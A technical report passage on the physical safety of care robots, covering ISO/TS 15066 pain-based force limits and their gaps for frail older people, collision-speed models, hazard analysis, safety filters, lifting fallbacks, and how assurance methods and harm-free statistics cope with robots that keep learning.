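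This procedure imitates clamping, in which a robot traps a body part against something and keeps pressing. In a brief impact, the force peaks within a fraction of a second and the body part can move away. To study impacts, researchers swing a weighted pendulum at a volunteer, a little faster each time, until a blow hurts. The pain threshold lies between the last two blows, so they use the midpoint as their estimate.

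The Mainz team tested only clamping. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that ISO/TS 15066 allows twice the clamping limit for an impact shorter than half a second. The standard allows no increase for the skull, forehead or face.

Each body part has a force limit and a pressure limit, because pressure also depends on the area of contact:

$$p = \frac{F}{A}$$

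The clamping limits at the breastbone are a force of 140 newtons and a pressure of 120 newtons per square centimetre. A robot that presses there with a corner of one square centimetre reaches the pressure limit first, at 120 newtons. If it presses with a padded forearm over 50 square centimetres, it reaches the force limit first, with the pressure still below 3 newtons per square centimetre.

Contact within the limits can still hurt. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) follows ISO/TS 15066 in using the third quartile of volunteers' pain thresholds, so three out of four volunteers have already reported pain at a limit set this way.

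### Who the volunteers were

Later teams have repeated and extended the Mainz work, mostly with young men. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports pendulum impacts on the upper arm and thigh. The largest series, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg, covered clamping and impact. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the Magdeburg results can be used to check the older limits, which came partly from published literature and estimated factors.

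| Tests | Volunteers | Type of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Mainz, described by DGUV | About 100 healthy adults | Clamping at 29 points |
| Fraunhofer | 112 men and women of working age (16 to 67) | Clamping and impact at 28 points |
| Park and colleagues | 90 men aged 20 to 50 | Clamping at 15 points |
| Han and colleagues | 40 men aged 20 to 29 | Clamping at 29 points |
| *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* | 37 men aged 19 to 32 | Impact on the upper arm and thigh |

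None of the four later series included anyone over 67, and the researchers screened out people who were ill. Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, stroke, heart disease, artificial joints or abnormal sensation, and anyone with a bruise at the test site. The team that tested the 37 men also excluded people taking medication. These precautions are sensible in experiments that deliberately hurt people, but they would rule out most care home residents.

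Even for healthy people, the newer measurements are often well below the official limits. In the tests by Han and colleagues, clamping began to hurt at about 50 newtons on the breastbone, where ISO/TS 15066 allows 140. The Fraunhofer researchers proposed a limit of 110 newtons for a blunt impact there, where the specification allows 280. Their limit assumes a 70% male workforce, but women felt pain sooner at many body sites. Under their statistical model, an impact of about 56 newtons on the breastbone would hurt half of women. This matters for care robots because most very old people are women.

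Some of the variation between studies probably comes from what the researchers told people to report. Park and colleagues described the threshold as about half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door, whereas Han and colleagues asked for the first mild pain. The third quartile of threshold pressure on the forehead was 124 newtons per square centimetre in Park's study and 61 in Han's. A manufacturer could therefore cite published support for either of two pain limits, one about twice the other.

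Han and colleagues also kept pressing until volunteers could bear no more, which took about 246 newtons at the breastbone. A few volunteers had redness or minor bruising, and many were still tender to pressure at the breastbone or the base of the neck a day or two later. Han and colleagues suggest basing limits on this maximum, in industry and elsewhere, so that robots can work faster. That may be reasonable for a 25-year-old worker whose bruise fades within a week, but it would be a bad choice for care, where users heal slowly and faster robots bring little benefit.

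### Older people, illness and pain

Pain researchers have measured pressure thresholds in older people, though not for robot safety, and the results don't show a steady decline with age. In *Sex and age differences in mechanical, thermal and wetness perception*, older adults' threshold was about 20% lower than younger adults' at the heel, about 18% higher at the base of the spine, and not significantly different at the breastbone. *Age-associated changes in multimodal pain perception* reports no age difference for pressure, although its older volunteers were less sensitive to heat.

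Elsewhere, older people seem to tolerate more. *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values* found that volunteers in their early twenties were more sensitive than people aged 50 to 70 at the neck, but not at the leg or wrist. In *Reference Values of Joint‐Specific Pressure Pain Thresholds in Healthy Male Individuals*, healthy men over 50 had a higher pain threshold at the elbow than those under 30, but age made no difference at the knee, ankle, breastbone or forehead. In *Age-Related Changes in Pain Perception Are Associated With Altered Functional Connectivity*, the older group had higher thresholds at the finger, wrist and shoulder, yet rated the pain as stronger.

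Illness can have a clearer effect, at least locally. *Altered Pain Sensitivity in Elderly Women with Chronic Neck Pain* compared women of about 70 with and without chronic neck pain. Those with it had a pain threshold 24% lower at the neck but about the same at the shin.

A maker who repeated the Mainz experiment with healthy 70-year-olds might therefore arrive at similar limits, or even higher ones, and wrongly conclude that the robot could press just as hard on an old person. Early studies of healthy volunteers suggest that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the load at which pain begins, and this margin is what makes a pain limit safe. Suppose that pain begins at 50 newtons and bruising at 150. If age raises the pain threshold to 60 newtons while thinner skin lowers the bruising threshold to 50, the person bruises before feeling any pain. (These figures for age are an illustration,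 since nobody has measured both thresholds in frail people.)

The robot studies leave most of the conditions that make someone frail unexamined:

- Thin skin tears easily.
- A bone weakened by osteoporosis may break under a load that healthy bone withstands, and pain in the skin above it gives no indication of its strength.
- Blood thinners leave the pain threshold alone but can turn a trivial knock into a large bruise.
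- Numbness, for example from diabetic nerve damage, removes the warning altogether, so a test that waits for pain would continue until it injured the person.

The method also requires a volunteer who can tell pain from pressure and press a button or say "stop". Someone with advanced dementia, or someone who can't speak or move after a stroke, may be unable to do this. Recruiting older volunteers would therefore fill only part of the gap, because people with these conditions, who are among the least able to protect themselves from a robot, would still be hard to test.

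### From a force to a speed

The force of a collision appears only after contact, so a force limit alone can't determine how fast a robot may move. ISO/TS 15066 therefore converts force limits into speed limits with a simple model, which Zanella and colleagues derive step by step. In this model, the robot is a mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v$, the body part is a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the soft tissue between them is a spring of stiffness $k$.

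As the spring compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both move at the same speed, which follows from the conservation of momentum:

$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\,v$$

At that moment, the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The difference is stored in the spring:

$$\frac{1}{2}m_R v^2 - \frac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)v_*^2 = \frac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

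The quantity $\mu$ is the reduced mass. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ holds energy $F^2/2k$, so setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The impact limit is 280 newtons, twice the clamping limit of 140. If the robot's effective mass is 20 kg, the reduced mass is 800/60, or 13.3 kg, and the highest allowed speed is 280/√(13.3 × 25,000), or about 0.49 metres a second. In the specification's estimate, a robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so 20 kg could describe an arm with 30 kg of moving parts carrying 5 kg.

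The result depends heavily on the assumptions about the person:

| Assumption about the chest | Force limit | Reduced mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO impact limit, person free to move | 280 N | 13.3 kg | 0.49 m/s |
| Half that force, to allow for frailty | 140 N | 13.3 kg | 0.24 m/s |
| Impact limit proposed from the Fraunhofer tests | 110 N | 13.3 kg | 0.19 m/s |
| ISO clamping limit, person unable to move back | 140 N | 20 kg | 0.20 m/s |
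| ISO impact limit, person half as heavy | 280 N | 10 kg | 0.56 m/s |

Speed is proportional to force, so halving the force halves the speed. But no measurement supports a factor of one half for frailty, and the right factor could differ between skin and bone, or between two residents of the same care home. The row based on the Fraunhofer tests is more worrying, because it is lower than the row that allows for frailty even though it makes no such allowance itself.

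The clamping row may describe care better than the impact row. A factory worker is usually standing and can be pushed back, while a care user is often lying on a mattress or sitting against the back of a wheelchair. Zanella and colleagues argue that the calculation should then treat the body as immovable, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's whole effective mass. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit but still models the body as able to recoil, so it may underestimate the risk. A mattress gives a little, so the true value would fall between those given by the two models.

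In the last row, the formula allows a higher speed for a lighter person, because a light body moves away more easily and the tissue compresses less. This result is perverse for someone unsteady on their feet, because the danger to them is being pushed away.

The specification's lowest force limit, 65 newtons for clamping the face, is still far above the 1 newton at which the feeding arm stops.

### What the formula leaves out

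In the first row of the table, the robot hits the chest at 0.49 metres a second. The chest is moving backwards at 0.16 metres a second when the force peaks, and it speeds up further as the tissue springs back. Most adults would take a step and recover their balance, but someone who relies on a walking frame may fall. A hip that drops half a metre reaches the floor at about 3 metres a second, and the fall may break the hip even if the robot's blow leaves no mark.

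The pain limits also don't account for how long contact lasts. A person of 60 kg lying on a mattress presses on it with less than 1 newton per square centimetre on average, around a hundredth of the pressure limit for the breastbone. A person who can't turn over may still develop pressure ulcers within hours. A robot that supports someone in a chair all afternoon could likewise damage the skin while staying far below every pain limit. Zanella and colleagues say that standards have paid little attention to sustained contact, and that prolonged or repeated loading may strain tissues, joints and muscles in ways that collision limits don't cover.

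Joints are also at risk because a small force can act on them through a long lever. ISO/TS 15066 allows 160 newtons when a robot clamps the forearm. If a dressing robot pulled that hard at the wrist of an outstretched arm, half a metre from the shoulder, it would put a torque of 80 newton-metres on the joint, as much as a 16 kg weight hung from the wrist would. This might not harm the skin of the forearm, but it would probably injure a shoulder stiffened by a stroke. The safe limit for the shoulder depends on the joint's angle and range of motion, which the formula leaves out.

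A separate ISO draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), is more relevant to care because it covers intentional as well as accidental contact with moving machine parts, and has a category for sliding contact and a clause on lifting or moving a person. For a machine that keeps pressing, the draft allows 22 newtons if the contact can happen at any frequency, and 43 newtons if it happens to the same person no more than once a day. Both figures are far below the 140 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the chest. The draft's limits depend on frequency because bruises add up, which is relevant to a robot that dresses the same person every morning and evening.

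However, the draft concentrates on adults in general and excludes all contact above the shoulders, so it couldn't guide a feeding robot. It also excludes whatever follows the first contact, such as a fall or heart attack. ISO has since sent the draft back to its committee.

Test methods have similar gaps. ISO's document on measuring contact forces and pressures (ISO, 2023) excludes consumer and medical robots, though ISO says the methods can be used for them where appropriate. It also excludes friction, shearing and falling. A laboratory can therefore follow the document exactly without finding out whether a washing robot tears skin.

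### Crash tests and pig skin

Safety limits can also be based on injury instead of pain. Car safety engineers have long studied injury using crash dummies, accident reconstructions and tissue from people who have died. In some of the tissue experiments reviewed by Zanella and colleagues, researchers loaded pieces of skull until they broke and calculated the energy absorbed before breaking. Injury limits vary less between people than pain limits do, and they don't depend on anyone reporting a feeling, which makes them attractive for users who are numb or can't communicate.

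Measurements of what a body can bear mostly concern severe injuries. A robot that hits someone with too little energy to fracture the skull can still badly bruise the face. Dead tissue also doesn't reliably show how mild damage begins in a living person. Donated tissue often comes from old people, which could make it useful for assessing care robots, but only if researchers tested it for skin tears and small fractures at the speeds these robots move.

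Pig tissue allows experiments on milder injuries. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) studied shear, the sideways force that drags skin across the tissue beneath it. They used pigs' front feet in place of human hands, hung from a pendulum that could swing away like an arm. A second pendulum, standing in for the robot, struck the feet at an angle with a metal wedge, an unfinished metal edge or a thin metal sheet. The researchers made 1,080 impacts, varying the robot's mass from about 1.4 to 9.5 kg and its speed from 1 to 2 metres a second.

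The tests produced 107 cuts, 50 abrasions and 7 tendon injuries. About 19% of impacts at 70 degrees, which is nearly head-on, caused at least one of these injuries, compared with about 11% at 45 degrees. However, there were more abrasions at 45 degrees (31) than at 70 degrees (19). Breaking the skin took more than twice as much energy in these angled impacts as in earlier head-on tests.

With the unfinished edge, no cut or abrasion occurred below 0.78 joules. A robot with an effective mass of 20 kg reaches that energy at 0.28 metres a second. The 0.49 metres a second calculated for a blunt blow to the chest would therefore be too fast if the robot held something with a rough edge near a hand. The 0.78-joule threshold is uncertain, because some cuts occurred at the lowest mass and speed tested.

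The experiment doesn't show that rubbing is safer than pressing, because the feet could swing away and each blow was short. A bathing robot rubs the skin repeatedly, often on an arm that rests on a surface and can't move away. Kirschner and colleagues note that shearing forces increase when a body part can't recoil, and that their result may not apply to heavier parts of the body. They expect human skin to be no tougher than pig skin, so their thresholds should be read as upper bounds for healthy hands. The threshold for a 90-year-old's forearm is probably lower, but the experiment can't show by how much.

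### The next set of limits

Zanella and colleagues report that ISO copied the 2016 limits unchanged into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. Work on a successor, ISO 15066-1, began on 23 June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from Germany's standards body, DIN. The new standard is to cover "biomechanical thresholds and data", and the project's title includes moving machine parts as well as robots.

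The entry doesn't mention older or ill people, or any age group. DGUV says the relevant committees have its newer impact results and will take them into account in the next revision, but those results come from people of working age. The new edition will therefore probably give better limits for workers, while makers of care robots will still have to guess how far to lower them for frail people, as they do under the footnote on elderly people in the draft of ISO 13482. Because DGUV funded its tests to protect employees, an equivalent series on frail people would need a different sponsor. It would also need a method that measures how skin and joints respond to loads well below those that cause pain.

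## Proofs, models and safety arguments for robots that change

A robot can keep every contact force within its limit and still injure someone by moving at the wrong moment, for example by letting go of a person who is still leaning on it. Engineers look for such hazards before anyone uses the robot, by working through the task on paper. They can then try to prove that the robot's plans and movements avoid those hazards, and set out the argument in a safety case. All of this is easier if the robot doesn't change after they analyse it.

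### Hazard analysis of a robot that holds a patient

MammoBot is a two-armed robot being developed at the University of York to support women with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. The patient must keep still in awkward positions, and staff can't hold her because of the radiation. The robot puts a support under each of her arms, tracks her posture with thermal sensors and uses force sensors in its wrists to adjust how hard it pushes. So far, the team has tried the prototype on a 50 kg mannequin and a colleague.

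To find hazards for *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues consulted radiographers, roboticists and a spinal injuries charity, and drew a flow chart of the procedure from starting the robot to releasing the patient. They then applied two methods that an earlier team had used on the dressing robot. SHARD is the step-by-step check for actions that are missing, unwanted, mistimed or wrong. With STPA, analysts look for unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly. The York team used STPA to study the people involved, and listed 35 unsafe actions by the radiographer or the patient, such as approving a posture before it is stable, and seven general kinds of mistake.

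Some of the hazards they rated as high, with the measures they chose, are:

| What goes wrong | What could happen | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The arms start moving before all checks are complete | The movement catches the patient unprepared | The motors stay off until the posture is valid and both patient and radiographer agree |
| Speech recognition misses the word "stop" | The arms keep moving | Several ways to stop, at least one of them safety-rated and independent of the screen |
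| The arms release the patient too soon | She loses her balance | Release only when she is stable and the arms have finished moving |
| The radiographer approves a plan based on an old posture | The arms follow an unsafe path | The robot discards outdated plans |

Many of the hazards came from bad timing or from someone misreading what the robot was doing, without any part failing, so a better force sensor would not prevent them. Most of the measures therefore delay the procedure until certain conditions are met, which makes safety depend less on people's timing.

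The team rated severity by judgement and worked from a model of the procedure, without observing patients. They describe the results as a starting point for later testing, which is fair, because a paper exercise can find only the hazards that its participants think of. They also warn that SHARD's findings are much less useful if the finished robot differs from the design they analysed. That difference can grow after delivery if the robot learns.

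MammoBot could face a mild version of this problem, because the team wants it to keep a profile of each patient and use earlier sessions to improve later ones. Their rules allow the profile to affect comfort but not to override a safety check. This is sensible because a patient comes for screening only once every three years, and her shoulder may have stiffened since the robot last raised her arm.

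### A planner that predicts where people will walk

Hazard analysis produces a list of things to prevent. For some of them, engineers can go further and calculate how likely a plan is to succeed. Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks*, did this for a mobile robot that patrols a home to check on a frail person. The planner works as follows:

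1. It represents the home as a graph. The simulated home had 30 points, called nodes, and lines called edges joined neighbouring nodes in sight of each other.
2. Each edge has a length and a risk level, which is higher in cluttered or busy areas. The risk level stands for three probabilities: that the robot crosses the edge ($P_s$), that it stays where it is for now ($P_r$) and that it fails in a way that ends the mission ($P_f$).
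3. The planner predicts the person's route, assuming that they take the shortest one, and raises the risk on edges where the two might meet.
4. It finds the shortest route and the route with the highest chance of success. For both it uses versions of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network.
5. A program called PRISM calculates the probability of reaching the destination on each of the two routes, and the robot takes the better one.

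The last step is probabilistic model checking. Instead of running many simulations and counting successes, the program computes the probability directly from the model, including every possible sequence of delays and retries. For a single edge, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let $q$ be the chance that the robot eventually gets across. It either crosses at once or stays put and faces the same situation again:

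$$q = P_s + P_r\,q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{P_s}{1-P_r}$$

If the robot crosses with probability 0.90, waits with probability 0.09 and fails with probability 0.01, then $q$ is 0.90/0.91, or about 0.989. The chance of completing a route is the product of the $q$ values along its edges.

Hamilton and colleagues give an example in which the robot's best route had a 97% chance of success until the planner predicted that the person would cross it. The chance then fell to 40%, and the robot switched to a detour with a chance of about 96%. The values for single edges below are an illustration, chosen to match those totals:

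| Route | Before the prediction | After the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, three edges | 0.989 × 0.989 × 0.989 = 0.97 | 0.989 × 0.636 × 0.636 = 0.40 |
| Detour, four edges | 0.989 × 0.989 × 0.989 × 0.989 = 0.96 | 0.96 (the person isn't expected there) |

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the route with the lowest total edge weight. Probabilities multiply along a route, so a planner can give each edge a weight of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability of crossing it successfully. The route with the lowest total is then the one most likely to succeed. When the person's predicted path passes through one node on the direct route, the risk rises on the edges into and out of that node. The direct route's total rises from 0.03 to 0.92 while the detour's stays at 0.04, so the planner chooses the detour.

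The team also simulated 25,000 missions at each of eleven levels of human unpredictability. The robot completed 99.8% of missions when the person was fully predictable, 95.9% at the halfway level and 88.5% when the person was fully unpredictable. Waiting too long counted as a failure, so many failures may have been harmless.

The researchers later tested a more developed version on TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a home-like setting. Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, describes missions based on preparing a simple meal, in which the robot moved between rooms and fetched objects while sharing the space with a person. When the planner predicted a conflict, the robot took another route or asked the person to move, and if neither worked, it waited. Stefanakos reports that it operated safely even when people didn't move as predicted, because its sensors prevented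 collisions. Its safety therefore didn't depend on the planner alone.

The calculation is exact, but it describes the model. A 96% chance of success means that the robot will probably reach its destination, but it does not directly measure the chance of an injury. In the simulations, the robot asked even a fully predictable person to move in about 45% of missions, and the researchers assumed that the person would cooperate. A real resident might not understand the request, or might fall while getting out of the way, and the mission would still count as a success in the model if the robot then reached the kitchen.

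The 2022 planner also leaves out what the robot does after it arrives. This matters little for a patrol robot, but when a robot crosses a bedroom to lift someone, most of the risk comes from the lift.

### Safety filters and what they assume about the person

Engineers can't analyse a movement before the robot has learned it. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) describe this problem in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, for factory robots that learn by watching people. Traditional assurance assumes a finished system, so each newly learned task would need its own assessment. This applies even when the demonstration is safe, because the robot's hands and body differ from the teacher's and it may move differently. For example, a carer could show a robot how to raise a person's stiff arm gently, and the robot could reach the same end position by pulling harder.

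Eder and colleagues discuss "just-in-time" certification, which moves part of the assessment to the time of use. Engineers write the safety requirements in a form that a runtime monitor can check. The monitor has to check only what the robot is doing now, which is far easier than checking everything it might ever do.

A simple monitor waits until the robot is near a limit and then stops it. A safety filter acts sooner, by changing each movement that the policy proposes as little as it can while keeping the robot within its limits. Many filters use a quantity $h$ that is positive when the situation is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only movements that satisfy the barrier condition:

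$$h \ge 0 \text{ in the safe set}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly far from the limit, where $h$ is large, but only slowly near the limit and not at all at the limit. If the condition always holds, then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a robot that starts in the safe set, where $h$ is never negative, stays there.

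For a dressing robot pulling a sleeve, $h$ could be the largest safe pull minus the current pull, $F_{\max} - F$. Suppose the arm and fabric behave like a spring of stiffness $k$. Pulling at speed $v$ then raises the force at a rate $kv$, and the barrier condition becomes a speed limit:

$$v \le \frac{\alpha\,(F_{\max} - F)}{k}$$

With illustrative values of 20 newtons for $F_{\max}$, 2 per second for $\alpha$ and 200 newtons per metre for $k$, the robot may start pulling at up to 20 centimetres a second. When the pull reaches 10 newtons, the limit is 10 centimetres a second, and at 20 newtons the robot must stop pulling. These limits hold whatever the policy has learned, which makes filters attractive for robots that keep learning.

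The proof depends on facts about the person, however, and any of them could be wrong:

- The limit may be too high. If this person's shoulder is injured at 12 newtons, the filter will allow a harmful pull while working exactly as designed.
- The stiffness may be wrong. If the robot has no force sensor and estimates the pull from how far it has stretched the sleeve, a stretch of 10 centimetres gives an estimate of 20 newtons. With a stiff shoulder and a true $k$ of 600, the pull is 60.
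- The person may move. At 18 newtons, the filter allows the sleeve to stretch by 2 centimetres a second. If the person jerks their arm away at 30, the robot must follow it at 28. If it can manage only 10, no available movement satisfies the condition, and the pull passes the limit in about a twentieth of a second.

In the last case the filter has become infeasible, meaning it has no safe command left to give. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that this can happen when a policy keeps proposing unsafe movements and only a filter at the boundary holds it back. They recommend training the policy to avoid the boundary. They also suggest that the robot predict a pessimistic safety margin for each action, such as one that the true margin falls below in at most 5% of test trials. If no action has a positive pessimistic margin, the robot should switch to a fallback its designers have defined.

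This is good advice, but the 5% applies to people like those in the trials. If everyone in them had healthy shoulders, the margin could be too optimistic much more often for someone recovering from a stroke. Designers can reduce this problem by adding a force sensor with a low force limit and by measuring each person's range of motion before the first session. Eder and colleagues similarly suggested that a factory robot might need calibrating to its operator. In care, someone would have to repeat the calibration as the person's condition changed.

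### Why a lifting robot can't just stop

When York's planner finds no safe route, the robot waits, which is usually a good fallback for a machine that isn't holding anyone. If a lifting robot waits with a person in its arms, the arms may press on the person's chest or thighs, and the person may panic, slide or need help urgently. If the grip is faulty, stopping does nothing to prevent a fall.

An automatic fallback movement can also be the wrong choice. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, cite a driverless taxi in San Francisco that misread its situation and pulled over when it should have stayed still, dragging a pedestrian across the street. But staying still may be dangerous while a robot is lifting someone. The robot must understand its situation correctly to choose the right fallback, and a fault may prevent it from doing so.

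MammoBot raises a related problem, although it supports its patients without lifting them off a seat. According to Stefanakos and colleagues, a stop can leave the patient uncomfortable and only partly positioned, while an early release can take away support that she needs. After a fault, they want the robot to move into a low-force, low-rigidity posture before anyone intervenes. This suits a patient who can sit safely in her wheelchair until helpers reach her. But softening the arms would drop a patient during a full lift, and it removes support from a MammoBot patient who depends on them to stay upright, a hazard that Stefanakos and colleagues rate as high.

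The right fallback for a lift therefore depends on where the person is. A designer might plan a transfer from bed to wheelchair along these lines (the plan is an illustration):

| Position when the fault occurs | Fallback | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the bed | Lower the person onto the mattress | Controlled lowering, with or without power |
| Between bed and chair | Hold the person, then slowly go back or finish | Brakes that lock without power, and at least one arm joint after another that still moves smoothly |
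| Above the chair | Lower the person if the chair is in place, otherwise hold | A separate check of the chair's position |
| Anywhere, if the arms can't move | Hold the person until a carer lowers the arms by hand | Brakes, an alarm, a manual release and a carer nearby |

Holding can be safe for a few minutes but not for an hour. A maker who relies on it has to state how long help may take to arrive, which is much easier to do for a hospital than for the home of someone who lives alone. The fallback should also work without the learned policy, since the policy may be what failed.

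On-site learning makes this planning harder. If a robot finds a quicker path to the chair, it may carry the person over a stretch of floor where none of the planned fallbacks works. The designer could prevent this by letting the robot learn only paths that stay low and close to the bed or chair.

### York's methods for arguing that a learned system is safe

Hazard analyses, proofs and fallbacks are separate pieces of evidence, and a safety case has to connect them. York's best-known method for learned components is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages. For software that finds the mouth in a feeding robot's camera image, they might look like this:

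1. Scoping: engineers take a safety requirement for the whole robot, such as keeping the fork away from the eyes, and decide what the mouth finder must contribute.
2. Requirements: they turn this into something they can test, such as locating the mouth to within one centimetre.
3. Data: they collect images that match the intended use, including people lying on pillows, wearing oxygen tubes or with one side of the face drooping after a stroke.
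4. Learning: they train the model, test it and record their choices.
5. Verification: they check the model against the requirements, using data that played no part in training.
6. Deployment: they install the model and test it as part of the robot.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with a written argument that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions, which makes gaps easier to find. An assessor who reads that the training images show "adults eating at home" can ask how many of those adults had had a stroke. But AMLAS takes the requirements for the whole robot as given, so if the hazard analysis missed choking, even a perfect AMLAS argument about finding the mouth won't reveal that omission.

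AMLAS also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before delivery. Many care robots' control policies learn by trial and error in simulation, as AIREC's lifting policy did. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to this kind of learning. They replace the fixed datasets with plans for training, testing and verification, and require any simulator to reproduce real dynamics and cover the conditions of use. They also advise judging whole sequences of actions, because each action changes the situation the robot faces next.

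The example is a simulated vehicle that must reach its goal at least 60% of the time while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe areas. It illustrates the steps, but a care robot would need a simulator that reproduces how a frail body bends, slips and bruises, and nobody has most of the measurements needed to build one.

A companion method called SACE covers the whole autonomous system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an eight-stage process for building a safety case for systems in "complex but known" settings. Engineers analyse the system in its environment and derive safety requirements from the results. A care home may be known when they analyse it, but residents weaken, furniture moves, and the robot changes as it learns. The process is iterative, so engineers could repeat it after each change, but they could hardly do so for every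 robot in every home.

Neither AMLAS nor its adaptation therefore gives a maker an argument that stays valid while a robot learns on site. Four of the researchers behind AMLAS address part of this problem in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023). They explain that retraining a model may invalidate its safety case, because even a small change in the data can affect the model unpredictably. Under current practice, the maker would then have to repeat the whole AMLAS process.

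One proposal is to repeat only the safety work affected by a change. The maker first identifies assumptions in the safety case that could stop being true and builds monitors for them. For example, if a speech recogniser learned from adult voices, a monitor checks for other voices. A lifting robot could monitor whether the user can still hold their head up and use their legs to help. A rise in emergency stops could be another warning. When a monitor detects a change, people assess how it affects the safety case and decide what to retrain and what to check again.

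This could work well for a maker that retrains its fleet a few times a year. However, Picardi and colleagues consider only offline retraining and expect the assessment to depend on human judgement. Nobody can review all the changes each day if 1,000 robots adjust themselves every night.

### How many harmless transfers are enough

If a safety argument is incomplete, a long record without injuries might seem to fill the gap. Suppose each transfer has the same probability $p$ of causing serious harm, and one transfer doesn't affect the next. The chance of $n$ transfers without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

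$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that serious harm occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 transfers, a maker therefore needs about 300,000 transfers with no serious harm. At six transfers a day, this would take 137 years in one home or 50 days in 1,000 homes. If serious harm occurs once, the maker needs about 474,000 transfers in total, which would take 79 days in 1,000 homes.

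The fifty-day figure assumes that all 1,000 robots run the same version throughout. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that a test of an AI model examines a fixed version and remains valid until the next update. If the maker of the lifting robot releases an update every 30 days, each version completes at most 180,000 transfers before the next one replaces it, so no version reaches 300,000, even if the fleet runs for ten years without an injury.

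| Robots that count as the same | Transfers without harm | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 homes for 50 days, no updates | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 homes, an update every 30 days | 180,000 per version | 1 in 60,000 |
| One home for a year, with its own fixed tuning | 2,190 | 1 in 730 |
| One home, with tuning that changes every 30 days | 180 per version | 1 in 60 |

The last two rows show why tuning each robot to its user weakens this kind of evidence so much. Once every robot behaves differently, a clean record in one home is less informative about a robot in another. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue more generally that AI systems that keep learning should be evaluated on how they develop over time, not as if they were frozen at release. For a lifting robot, this could mean running the learning process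 on many simulated users for a simulated year and checking how the robot behaves at the end.

Restarting the count from zero after every update is probably too strict. A new version usually shares its motors, brakes and most of its behaviour with the old one, and evidence about what they share remains useful. But the maker needs a reason to believe that the update left the risk unchanged, and Picardi and colleagues explain why a small change in training data isn't a sufficient reason.

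Differences between users weaken the statistics even when the robots don't learn. In a fleet serving 1,000 homes, for example, 990 residents might never be at risk, while ten with very fragile bones suffer serious harm once in 1,000 transfers. The fleet average would be one in 100,000, but each of the ten could expect about two serious injuries a year. Makers can partly correct for this by reporting results separately for frail groups, but each group then needs its own 300,000 transfers to support the same claim.

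### How makers could let robots learn

The most direct solution is to confine learning within fixed limits, often called an envelope. The robot might adjust its lifting speed, the angle of its arms and the length of its pauses, but only within ranges that the maker has tested. The safety claim then covers the whole envelope, so adjustments inside it don't create an unassessed robot. EU and US legal rules on planned changes follow the same idea.

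A small envelope is practical to test. Five adjustable settings give 32 combinations of highest and lowest values, and a laboratory can try them all on mannequins of several sizes. The worst combination may still lie between these extremes, for example at a moderate speed that sets a person swinging. A pooled record of harmless transfers covers the tunings that robots actually used, which may rarely include the most dangerous ones. An envelope that limits only force and speed also wouldn't prevent the hazards found in the MammoBot study, where the robot made an acceptable movement too early. It would also need limits on timing and sequence, such as never releasing a person before a sensor in the seat registers their weight.

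Staged release deals with updates from the maker. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious harm to one in 1,000 transfers. If the maker sends it to 1,000 homes at once, about 300 people will be seriously harmed within 50 days, unless someone notices and withdraws it. If it goes to ten homes first, those 50 days will include 3,000 transfers and about three serious harms, with a 95% chance of at least one. However, an update that causes one serious harm in 20,000 transfers would pass this stage without incident 86% of the time. It would then reach the larger fleet with a rate of serious harm five times the target.

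Choosing the first ten homes is difficult too. If the maker picks sturdy users who can call for help, the trial provides little evidence about other users. Including the frailest users makes it more informative but exposes them to an untested version first.

Re-testing before release would spare those users some of the risk. A maker can keep a permanent set of tests, add every past accident and near miss to it, and run the whole set on each new version. Running 300,000 simulated transfers might take only days. They would show that the new version is safe for simulated bodies, which helps catch mistakes that the maker already knows how to represent. They can't replace the count of real transfers, because the policy learned in the simulator and may share its errors.

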